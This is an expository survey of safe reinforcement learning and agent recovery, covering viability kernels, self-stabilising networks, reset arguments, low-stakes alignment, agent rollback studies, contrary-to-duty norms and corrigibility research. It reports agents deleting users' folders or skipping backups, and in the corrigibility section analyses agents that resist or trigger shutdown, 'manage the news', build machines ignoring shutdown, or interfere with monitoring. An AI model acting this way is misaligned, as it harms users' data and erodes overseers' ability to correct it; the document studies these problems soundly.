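The penalty needed also depends on the rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for reaching a stable position, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned a reward for being near the right height, regardless of its speed, the penalty had to be 111 times the reward for one step. In some states near the right height, a crash was already unavoidable, but the satellite still earned high rewards until it crashed.

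The result doesn't apply to problems in which the designer allows some risk. At the penalty that balances risk against reward, safe and unsafe actions can be equally valuable, so a policy that always fails can also be optimal. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks that approximate the value function.

Some states in the kernel are more precarious than others. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, count how many actions in each state keep the agent in the kernel. In their five-state toy spaceship example, state 5 is a crash and state 4 always leads to one. State 3 is in the kernel, but only one action there avoids a crash. Heim and colleagues also learn this count by trial and error, which reduces failures during training but doesn't guarantee safety until learning has finished.

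*Entropy regularisation* steers an agent away from states with few safe actions without counting those actions. The agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. A safe agent gets little of this bonus where few actions are safe, so it prefers states with more safe actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) combines the bonus with a penalty for failure and studies the result in finite, deterministic problems.

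The resulting policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it completely safe. A large enough penalty can make each unsafe action arbitrarily unlikely, and the most likely action in each state is then safe. A larger bonus requires a larger penalty. In simulation, the researchers trained a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot without disturbances, then added random noise to the agents' actions. Agents trained with a larger bonus withstood more noise but performed worse: the pendulum stayed further from its target angle, and some hopping robots learned to stand still.

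Wang and Zhang run the deletion procedure itself, but on recorded data instead of a known model. In each round, a recorded step counts as a success if it causes no violation and leads to a state that survived the previous round. A neural network estimates how often each state leads to success, and the algorithm deletes states whose estimate is below a threshold, normally 0.1. Deletions are permanent, so a wrongly deleted state can cause the deletion of other safe states that lead to it. To limit this, the algorithm keeps any recorded state followed by a long enough safe stretch.

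The learned set provably contains no state outside the true kernel if transitions are deterministic and the network's estimates are accurate enough. To recover the whole kernel, the data must also show a safe way to continue from every state in it, with a high enough probability. For example, if the people who collected the data never braked hard, the data contain no evidence that hard braking could keep the car safe.

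Wang and Zhang tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. They compared it with FVI, an earlier method that uses the known equations of motion, and FISOR, which learns a discounted safety value from the same recorded data.

| Method | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
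| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 seconds |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |

Wang and Zhang's method agrees most closely with the reference solution, but it accepts a few states from which safety cannot be maintained. FISOR rejects far more safe states but accepted no unsafe ones in the test. Rejecting safe states is the better error for someone who needs a guarantee from every state.

On 17 standard driving and robotics tasks, Wang and Zhang's method kept the average cost within the limit every time and had the lowest average cost of the seven methods they compared. These tasks don't test safety from individual states.

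Eisele and colleagues also want to prevent failures during training. Their agent starts with some recorded data and learns several models of the environment. Where the models disagree, the method treats the situation as unsafe. It then trains a safety filter inside the learned models, so mistakes at this stage cause no real damage. The filter replaces a rejected action with the closest one it considers safe. As the agent collects more data, the models agree in more situations and the filter becomes less restrictive.

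Eisele and colleagues tested this on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a target, and on a simulated walking robot whose state has 17 dimensions. The method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods, with at most one failure per training run on the cart. An otherwise similar method without a safety mechanism performed both tasks better but failed far more often. The filter is safe only if the learned models are accurate wherever they agree with one another. The researchers checked this by experiment but didn't prove it.

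### Dimension, model error and caution

The size of the state space is the most obvious obstacle to computing a kernel. With 100 grid points per dimension, a two-dimensional system has 10,000 points, a six-dimensional one has a trillion, and the walking robot would have 10³⁴. A language model's transcript doesn't have a fixed set of dimensions.

La Rocca and colleagues reduce the computation for robot arms by finding only the edge of the kernel. They repeatedly solve an optimisation problem whose solution starts exactly on the edge, then train a neural network on the results. On systems with up to six dimensions, their method was more than twice as accurate as the best alternative for the same computing time. It assumes that the arm moves smoothly and is safe exactly when it can come to rest within its limits. Six dimensions are only enough for a three-joint arm, since each joint has a position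 and a speed.

A kernel can also be wrong because its model is wrong. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 m/s each second, the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. A driver who relies on the original kernel and starts braking at 45 m will hit the wall at about 6 m/s. The designer can allow for this by assuming the weakest plausible braking, as with the barrier function above.

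The general version of this approach is a *robust viability kernel*, which contains the states from which one policy stays safe under every disturbance on a stated list. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) computes one for controlling an epidemic. To simplify the calculation, it lets the uncertain quantities take any value in a fixed range at each step, whatever happened before. The paper calls this a strong assumption. If bad years rarely follow one another, the kernel will exclude states that are safe in practice.

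Mistakenly excluding safe states can reduce performance, but it doesn't compromise safety if the remaining set is still controlled invariant. Otherwise, the designer may have excluded the only safe way out of a state that remains in the set. Wang and Zhang found that more caution helped only up to a point on a task in which a drone flies in a circle. Raising the deletion threshold from 0.005 to 0.2 reduced safety violations, but at 0.3 they became more common again and the reward also fell.

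Planning for the worst case can even leave the viability kernel empty. Suppose an adversary chooses the shocks in Doyen and De Lara's example. The deletion procedure first removes 0, because a shock can push the point out after either move. It then removes −1 and 1, because the controller has to move from either of them to 0, and the adversary can leave the point at 0. Aubin calls a set with an empty kernel a *repeller*.

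Massiani and colleagues recommend switching to a limit on risk when this happens, and they expect large penalties for failure to do more harm than good. A penalty can't steer an agent towards a safe policy if none exists. In Doyen and De Lara's example, a tolerance of 0.2 over 40 steps brings all three positions back into the kernel. A designer who insists on zero risk can guarantee safety for only one step from −1 or 1, and for none from 0.

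## Recovery and resets after an error

When no controller can keep a system inside a safe set for ever, a designer can ask for one that brings the system back after it leaves. A car that never leaves its viability kernel never hits the wall, but one that is only guaranteed to get back to the road may hit something on the way. A controller can also recover from an error only if the agent has not yet entered the failure set.

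### Self-stabilising systems

In 1974 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described networks that recover from any corruption of their stored data. He called them *self-stabilising*. Devismes, Tixeuil and Yamashita (2007), in *Weak vs. Self vs. Probabilistic Stabilization*, define the property by two conditions on a set of legitimate states:

- *Closure*: every run that starts in a legitimate state behaves correctly from then on.
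- *Convergence*: every run, whatever state it starts in, reaches a legitimate state in finite time.

Closure is much like forward invariance. Convergence is the new part, and it applies to every state, including those that no history could produce.

Dijkstra's example was a ring of machines that share a resource, such as a printer, that only one of them may use at a time. A token shows whose turn it is. If a fault creates extra tokens, the ring has to return to having exactly one.

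*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives a version that works as follows for three machines. Each machine stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read the number of the machine before it. The machines form a ring, so machine 0 reads machine 2's number.

- Machine 0 has the token if its number equals machine 2's. It passes the token on by adding 1 to its own number, or by going from 3 back to 0.
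- Machines 1 and 2 have the token if their number differs from the one before. They pass it on by copying that number.

The numbers start at 1, 1, 1. Machine 0 moves first and changes them to 2, 1, 1. Machine 1 then makes them 2, 2, 1, and machine 2 makes them 2, 2, 2. Only one machine has a token at each step. If a fault then changes the numbers to 0, 2, 0, all three machines have a token.

| Move | Numbers | Machines with a token | Score |
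|---|---|---|---|
| After the fault | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1 and 2 | 6 |
| Machine 0 adds 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Machine 1 copies | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Machine 2 copies | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The proof uses a score based on a number that no machine held just after the fault, in this case 1. The score is three times the number of steps machine 0 needs to reach 1, plus 2 if machines 0 and 1 differ, plus 1 if machines 1 and 2 differ. Until the ring reaches a legitimate state, every move by any machine lowers the score by at least 1, so the ring recovers within six moves. For n machines, the limit grows in proportion to n².

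The result depends on how the machines take turns. *Self-stabilizing mutual exclusion on a ring, even if K=N* (Hoepman, 1999) proved that a ring of three machines needs only two numbers to recover from an error if one machine moves at a time. If all three moved at once, the ring could alternate between 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 for ever, with three tokens in both states.

Self-stabilisation does not guarantee safety during recovery. While the ring is recovering, two machines may use the printer at once. If a single collision counts as failure, the ring can fail even though it always recovers. The proof also assumes that no new fault occurs before recovery is complete.

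Finally, the machines can never stop checking. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* explains that the fault itself could have produced a stored signal that all is well. Likewise, a note in a coding agent's memory that a backup exists may be wrong.

### Being able to return

A weaker requirement is that a way back always exists. In *computation tree logic*, a notation for statements about branching futures, this is

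AG EF reset

AG means "in every state of every possible run", and EF means "at least one possible run from here eventually reaches". The formula is true if the system can get from every reachable state to a reset state. An agent cannot recover from failure, so the formula can hold for it only if the failure set is unreachable or the designer leaves it out.

Devismes and colleagues call the corresponding property *possible convergence*. Dijkstra required convergence to be certain, which is closer to AG AF reset, where AF reset means that every possible run eventually reaches a reset.

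Suppose the coding agent has overwritten the wrong file and is in the error state E, but a good backup exists. The agent could restore the file at any time, so EF reset is true in E. The formula requires only that some sequence of available actions leads to a reset, so it holds even if the agent's policy always carries on with the task and never restores the file.

A policy that sometimes restores the file may still do so too late. If the agent restores the file with probability 0.001 at each step, and every other step leads to failure with probability 0.01, it fails before restoring the file in 91% of cases.

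Devismes and colleagues show that a system that can recover from an error will eventually do so with probability 1 if it has finitely many states and chance decides which machines move next, with every option having some probability. This can make otherwise impossible tasks achievable. For example, identical machines in a chain cannot be guaranteed to elect a leader, because machines in mirrored positions may keep making the same move at the same time, but random timing eventually breaks the symmetry. A trained policy offers no such guarantee, because training may have made the useful action extremely unlikely.

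The formula is more useful as a check on the environment than on the agent. If it fails, the environment has dead ends, such as the states after the last backup is deleted, and the designer can remove the actions that lead to them. Even when there is a way back, the agent may not take it, and for language models experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Learning a way back

Agents that learn by trial and error need to survive while they learn. Most methods for exploring an unknown environment assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before such a method had explored much. People are more careful than this, as when skiers avoid a slope into a valley that has no lift out.

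Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. They call its exploration safe if some return policy satisfies

E[P(reach s₀ | S_T, return policy)] ≥ p

where p is a chosen probability, such as 0.99. The expectation covers the possible states at the time of recall and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. This is a guarantee from the start, because it averages over the states in which the recall might find the agent. With p = 0.99, the agent may be in a hopeless dead end on 1% of recalls.

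Moldovan and Abbeel require the same return policy to work in every environment the agent considers possible. In one of their examples, the agent has two equally likely maps and doesn't know which is right. Each has a way home, but the routes differ. They count the trip as unsafe, even though a return route certainly exists and AG EF reset would be true on both maps.

Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so the method uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It first computes the best policy for returning, penalizing actions whose results are uncertain. It then looks for the most informative exploration that meets that condition. In experiments that included a simulated Martian landscape, the method explored more effectively than standard methods.

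Robots in training usually attempt a task many times, and a person has to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) aim to reduce this work by training one policy to do the task and a return policy to undo it.

The reset policy earns a high reward in states that resemble the starting ones, such as standing upright for a walking robot. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the policy's value for an action estimates the probability that the robot could still get back afterwards. The method checks this estimate before every action of the task policy, and if it is too low, the reset policy takes over immediately. The check applies to each state the robot visits, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's condition applies to an average.

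In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to learn the task. A simulated robot learned to push a puck as well as it did under ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. Another simulated robot, which ran near a cliff, performed better than under ordinary training and needed about a tenth as many manual resets.

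The method still needs some manual resets, especially early in training, when the value estimates are poor. The estimates can also be wrong in unfamiliar states, which is a serious weakness after an unexpected error. To reduce this risk, the method can train several estimates and hand over control if any of them is too low.

Eysenbach and colleagues start from the intuition that reversible sequences of actions are safe. That is reasonable for a robot that can put a block back where it was, but not for a software agent that publishes a password and then deletes the post.

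Recovering from an error often doesn't require a full return to the start. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a recovery policy that only has to reach a nearby safe state. A separate *safety critic* predicts the discounted probability of a future violation after each action. If the task policy proposes an action whose predicted risk is above a limit, the recovery policy acts instead. Both the critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded data that include some violations, so the robot doesn't have to discover every danger itself.

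The task policy has to learn from these interventions, or it will keep proposing the same unsafe actions. The method therefore trains it as if its proposed action had led to what happened next. Recovery RL's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and three times better on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles.

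The formal problem in *Recovery RL* limits the risk only at the start of a run, but the switching rule applies at every step. No action in E can meet a limit of 1%, so the rule would switch to the recovery policy there, and a well-trained recovery policy would repair. The rule therefore improves behaviour in E without providing the guarantee.

### Asking for help

These methods can learn about dead ends from recorded accidents or from their own experience, but they may have neither. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't find out which is which without trying one, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

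Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone periodically resets the agent. Another approach is to judge the agent only by how well it does from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell then counts as a success, because every action there is equally bad. A safety limit that depends on what is achievable in each state has the same weakness. Once the coding agent has destroyed the last backup, such a limit no longer rules out any action.

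Their own solution is to give the agent a mentor. When the current state is unlike anything the agent has seen, it asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent also assumes that what it learns in one state applies to similar states, but less reliably as the similarity decreases. They prove that over T steps, the reward the agent loses compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T, so the average loss per step and the rate of questions approach zero. This result requires no resets and holds even with infinitely many states.

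The drawback is slow learning when states differ in many ways. If the state has n dimensions, the bound on the total loss grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). To halve the bound on the average loss, the agent needs 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten. Real performance may be much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

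The theorem compares the agent and the mentor from the same starting state, so it is another guarantee from the start. It also allows the agent to be as unsafe as the mentor. Still, an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations should ask in many states that follow an error, which can help if the mentor is able to answer in time.

A small average risk is not enough when a single error is catastrophic. At an average risk of 0.0001 per step, a catastrophe is almost certain within 100,000 steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, for agents whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, the chance of one over the whole run goes to zero.

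### The reset argument

Operators of software agents often rely on something simpler. They run each task in a fresh environment, and when the task ends or goes wrong, they discard the environment and start again. The agent then never begins a task in E, so a guarantee from the start seems to be enough. This argument has four premises:

1. The guarantee limits the risk of harm within one task.
2. Someone notices an error and resets the system before serious harm occurs.
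3. The reset restores everything that affects later behaviour.
4. People can undo or tolerate any effects outside the restored system.

If they all hold, every task begins in a state drawn from the same initial distribution μ, whatever happened before. The same limit δ then applies to each task, and the probability of at least one failure in n tasks is at most

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

Resets can make a large difference. The coding agent that always carries on after an error has errors in 1% of tasks and a 50% chance of disaster after each one. Over 50 tasks, the chance of at least one disaster is 22% if every task starts in the normal state. The chance is 39% if an agent that escapes disaster starts the next task in E and faces the same 50% risk again.

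But even a perfect reset doesn't stop risk from adding up. An agent that always repairs has a risk of only 0.001 per task. If its tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

| Number of tasks | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the total risk over 1,000 tasks below 1%, the operator would need a risk of about 0.00001 per task.

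If errors occur in 20% of tasks instead of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 50 tasks is more than 63%. Resetting between tasks does not lower this chance, because the error and the failure happen within the same task.

### Low-stakes alignment

Whether one expected failure in 1,000 tasks is acceptable depends on how bad a failure is. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano built a research programme around the case where such failures are acceptable. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

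Under this assumption, developers can correct a system after it makes mistakes by monitoring its decisions, judging a sample of them and continuing to train it on the results. Unlike restoring a backup, this changes the policy but not the state of the world. It still relies on similar premises, that each mistake does little harm and that retraining takes effect before the harm adds up.

Christiano wanted to separate two problems: finding a training objective that rewards the behaviour people want, and making sure that a system never does something terrible in a rare situation. The low-stakes assumption sets aside the second problem so that researchers can work on the first. Making this assumption about the setting doesn't establish that any particular deployment is low-stakes.

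Under this assumption, many standard online learning algorithms keep the total excess loss over T decisions roughly proportional to √T times the largest possible loss from one decision. Over a million decisions, that is about 1,000 times the largest loss. This may be tolerable if the largest loss is a badly worded email, but not if it is a deleted database.

The assumption can fail in several ways. A single command can delete the last backup. Thousands of copies of a model can make the same mistake before anyone has retrained it, so decisions that are harmless individually can together cause serious harm. A capable system might also interfere with its own monitoring or training, so developers could no longer rely on retraining to correct it. Christiano's setting excludes systems that could do this quickly, so someone has to establish separately that a real system can't.

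Plaut and colleagues doubt that developers can avoid high stakes by confining errors to the laboratory. They argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations after deployment, and a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. For such systems, low-stakes methods could still help produce a policy that performs well on average, but the operator would need other protection against rare disasters.

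### How recovery works in agent software

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for public evidence that recovery works in real use. The survey covered 50 systems up to 9 November 2026: 26 coding *harnesses* (which run a language model in a loop and carry out its tool calls), 12 platforms for long-running agents, and 12 research systems.

Hapuarachchi recorded the strongest available evidence for each of eight recovery mechanisms in each system. This produced 128 reports of real use, none of them for a research system. The run recovered fully in 19 cases, recovered partly in 54, and failed to recover in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10.

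| Mechanism | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Undoing the agent's changes | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs used for diagnosis and repair | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, validation checks and sandboxes | 39 | 3 |

The survey is better evidence of how recovery fails than of how often it fails, and these figures are not success rates. In 98 of the 128 cases, the evidence from users came only from issues filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. People file an issue when something breaks and rarely when an undo command works as expected. AI agents also did most of the labeling, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label.

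Of the 56 recovery guarantees stated for the 12 research systems, 12 had a formal definition or proof. Hapuarachchi found no evidence from real operation for any of the 56.

### Noticing the error in time

A reset helps only if someone triggers it early enough. In one case in the survey, a user asked a coding agent to set up a project and chose "allow always" when a package installation got stuck. The agent then ran a deletion command on the user's home folders. The approval step could have prevented this, but the user had switched it off.

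Some errors give the operator no reason to intervene. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 12 tasks that each required a protective step, such as making a backup before changing a file or checking access before a database query. In some runs, the service that performed this step failed temporarily.

The agent went on without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs when the faults targeted the protective service, and in 9 of 247 runs when the faults were random. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the user's task, so an operator who resets the system only when a task fails would have missed all 39.

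Protection was also missing in a third of the runs without any fault, often because the agent skipped the protective step from the outset. Most of the models were fairly old, such as GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, and one newer model, DeepSeek Flash, kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults. We can therefore infer little from these results about how often current models end up without the protection, but they do show that a finished task is poor evidence of a safe recovery.

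Ma and colleagues then added a check outside the model. Just before each sensitive action, the check tests whether the required protection is in place, regardless of how the agent reached that point. They observed no loss of protection in 576 runs with the check, compared with 97 cases in 288 runs without it. The check works much like a limit that applies in every state, although it covers only the actions that pass through it.

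Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking and 21 of 33 when the system also explained another way to meet the requirement.

### Restoring everything that matters

Many of the failures in Hapuarachchi's survey were incomplete resets. One user found that a revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. Some sessions resumed without their settings, and others resumed only after the user deleted old lock files by hand. Undo commands can also revert too much, as when one removed the user's unsaved work along with the agent's bad edit.

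Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured how much each part of a reset contributes. Their system saves a checkpoint of the model's context and the files in its working folder before each decision the model makes. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note about what went wrong. The system restores the context and the files, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

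They tested this with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the context was worse than not rewinding at all. The changes from the abandoned attempt stayed on disk, but the agent no longer had a record of making them.

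The system also helped agents that were already failing. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and continued each one from the same point, both with and without rewinding. With rewinding, 30% recovered, compared with 8% without it.

One task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. The agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue a set of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. It couldn't recreate the originals exactly without rewinding. Starting over restored them but discarded the finished repairs, and 26 fresh attempts all failed. When the agent could rewind, it returned to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and finished the task.

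These results depend on an outside check that reported the first failed requirement to the agent after each submission. In ordinary work, an agent may not know that it needs to rewind.

The agent needs the note from the failed attempt to avoid repeating its mistake, but the note also complicates the reset argument, because the new attempt doesn't begin in the original state. As with stored memories, the designer has to include such notes in the initial distribution μ.

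### Effects outside the system

A checkpoint can't restore what is no longer under the operator's control. AgentRewind restores files in the working folder, but it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It avoids repeating calls made before the checkpoint by reloading their results from a log.

Even without a reset, an agent may pay an invoice twice if it loses its connection before receiving a reply and tries again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends that the agent treat the payment as uncertain until it has checked the provider's records. The paper also cites a study of checkpoints and rollback in five agent frameworks, which demonstrated double payments, unauthorised forwarding of mail and a way around a malware check. None of the specialised recovery systems the paper reviews removes the need to compare the agent's records with those of outside services.

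*Compensation* is the usual remedy for an action the agent can't undo. For each step, the designer specifies a second step that offsets it, such as a refund for a payment. Three of the research systems in Hapuarachchi's survey had tested compensation for outside effects, but none of the 38 harnesses and platforms offered it. Two of the 38 could undo only their own internal writes when a later step failed. The others relied on preventing harmful actions, through human approval or a sandbox, and on restoring local files.

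Even when a compensating action is available, it may not fully undo the error. A refund returns the money, but a second email can't make the information in the first one confidential again. The agent then starts its next task with the first email already sent, and the operator needs a safety guarantee that holds from that state.

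## Duties after a violation, and corrigibility

An agent that has emailed confidential information to the wrong person can no longer obey the rule against doing so. If its specification contains only that rule, or only a limit on the probability of failure, then hiding the mistake is no worse under that specification than reporting it. A specification that is useful in every reachable state therefore needs rules for states that can be reached only by breaking another rule.

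Philosophers call such a rule a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives examples such as paying a fine for returning library books late and apologising to a friend you have hurt. Most people readily accept these duties, but expressing them in logic is surprisingly hard.

### Chisholm's puzzle

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences, given here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*:

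1. Jones ought to go to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones doesn't go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of duty, writes O for "it ought to be that". With g for going and t for telling, the sentences become

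O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t), ¬g

The first two premises imply O(t), because in an ideal world Jones goes and therefore tells his neighbours. The last two imply O(¬t). Jones then has both a duty to tell them and a duty not to, which the logic rules out. Dropping the ban on conflicting duties makes things worse, because in logics of this type a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

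Another option is to put the whole third sentence inside the duty, giving "it ought to be that if Jones doesn't go, he doesn't tell them". This removes the contradiction, but the new sentence adds no requirement. Jones goes in every ideal world, so any statement that begins "if he doesn't go" is trivially true there. Similarly, a rule against leaking data implies both "it ought to be that if the agent leaks data, it reports the leak" and "it ought to be that if the agent leaks data, it hides the leak".

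### Ranking the outcomes

A popular solution is to treat "B ought to be the case, given A" as a single idea, written O(B | A). This approach ranks all possible outcomes, and B is obligatory given A if B is true in the best outcomes where A is true. The philosopher Bengt Hansson developed it in 1969.

Chisholm's sentences fit the following ranking, from best to worst:

1. Jones goes and tells his neighbours.
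2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. He tells them he is coming and stays at home.

In the best outcome, Jones goes. Telling is better than not telling if he goes, and worse if he stays at home. The contradiction disappears because the duty to tell and the duty not to tell each apply only under their own condition.

The ranking also avoids a problem that James Forrester described in 1984. Suppose that if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently, and that Smith does murder him. Murdering someone gently entails murdering them, so in standard deontic logic, it follows that Smith ought to murder Jones. In a ranking, gentle murder is only the best of the outcomes that include a murder. Similarly, an instruction to delete as few records as possible after a mistake doesn't create a duty to delete any.

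Some logicians hold that a person's decision determines when a conditional duty takes effect, so Jones's duty not to tell begins once he has decided to stay at home. One objection, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people could then escape a duty by deciding to break it, even though they can still change their minds.

In a Markov decision process, the current state naturally separates what has already happened from what the agent can still choose. A coding agent that plans to overwrite the wrong file, but hasn't done so yet, still has a duty to leave it alone. The duties that follow an overwrite apply only in the error state E.

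### A rule for every state

Suppose a designer gives the coding agent three norms, in order of importance: avoid losing data; if data is lost, limit the loss; report what happened. The agent compares its actions by the first norm and uses a later norm only to break ties. This gives it something to do in every state:

| State | First norm that separates the actions | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Overwritten file, good backup | Avoid the loss | Repair, with a 10% risk of disaster instead of 50% |
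| Last good copy destroyed | Limit the loss | Stop writing to the disk, so that someone may recover fragments |
| Nothing more to save | Report | Tell the user which data is gone |

To use such a rule, the designer has to divide the failure set into better and worse states. A designer who treats failure as a single absorbing state can't distinguish between the last two rows.

A strict ordering can also produce silly results. If silence reduced the risk of further loss by even one in a billion, the agent would stay silent. The designer can prevent this by ignoring very small differences or by giving each norm a weight. The agent also need not carry out the most important duty first. Reporting first is often the best way to limit the loss, because the user may have another copy.

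### Training and checking agents with norms

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) trains agents by punishing actions that break a set of norms, and describes how this can fail after a violation. Suppose an agent ought to do *a*, and if it doesn't, it ought to do *b* rather than *c*. The method punishes *b* and *c* equally because both violate the duty to do *a*, so the agent has no reason to prefer *b*.

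With equal punishments, the coding agent would carry on after an error, because a repair takes two hours. Neufeld suggests that when an agent's own actions have made full compliance impossible, the designer might punish every available action, but by different amounts. The difference has to outweigh any extra reward for the worse action. If the worse action, c, earns 5 more than b, punishing c by an additional 3 won't change the agent's choice. Neufeld leaves open whether agents can learn such cases without a *normative supervisor*, a separate program that intervenes to enforce the norms.

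Designers can also check what a trained agent does after a violation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to see that an order is placed next. They check such a duty from the states that follow a violation. In one test, they forced the agent to make a forbidden move and then verified that, from the resulting state, it had a duty to reach a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7.

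This check starts from a reachable state, so it works even for violations too rare to appear in ordinary test runs. But it covers only the violations the designer thinks to force.

### Corrigibility

No list of norms will anticipate every mistake, so designers also want agents that let people correct them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such an agent must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it must preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. It also has a contrary-to-duty obligation to repair safety measures that break, or at least to notify the programmers.

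One simple case in research on corrigibility is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but should neither prevent nor cause the press. Any agents it builds should also obey shutdown commands. Apart from these requirements, it should pursue its normal goal.

An agent that values shutdown less than normal operation has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button, and an agent that values shutdown more has a reason to get someone to press the button. One proposal, *utility indifference*, adds a correction that makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent. Setting the correction once at the start isn't enough, because if the agent later wins a lottery, normal operation becomes more valuable and the agent again has a reason to prevent shutdown. Soares and colleagues note that an agent that takes many actions needs a separate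 correction for every partial history.

Even a correct adjustment doesn't make the agent build corrigible machines. Suppose it needs software for heavy construction machinery. Under its normal goal, a version that ignores shutdown commands is worth 100, and a version that obeys them is worth 99.9. The agent chooses the first because the adjustment cancels any loss after someone presses the shutdown button, however dangerous the machinery would then be. The agent itself would still shut down when told to, but its machines would keep running.

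The correction also gives the agent a reason to "manage the news". In another example, a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent prefers to build an arm that presses the agent's button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10.

Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements. They also did not settle how much an agent should sacrifice to stay corrigible. An agent that would sacrifice anything for corrigibility might waste resources checking again and again that it could shut down.

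A more recent proposal, *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals* (2025), replaces the shutdown button with a "Please Shut Down" button. The agent could refuse the request without penalty, and its reward for each action is what it would expect to receive if it refused. It therefore gains nothing by avoiding the button in advance. A small bonus for accepting the request then makes shutting down the better option. The post extends this to agents that the first agent builds, and tests the basic idea in simple grid worlds.

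### The basin-of-attraction argument

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to resist correction in the first place. Christiano thinks that an imperfect version may be enough. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) argues that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible over time, like a ball rolling towards the bottom of a valley. The argument has roughly five premises:

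1. The overseer wants the agent's understanding of their preferences to improve.
2. The agent knows this, even if it is wrong about many other preferences.
3. It acts on what the overseer wants, including when it changes itself or builds a successor.
4. These changes remove errors faster than they introduce new ones.
5. No single error is large enough to disable the process.

If all five conditions hold, many slightly flawed agents converge on roughly the same behaviour. Such an agent recovers only if it starts close enough to that behaviour, whereas a self-stabilising network recovers from any state.

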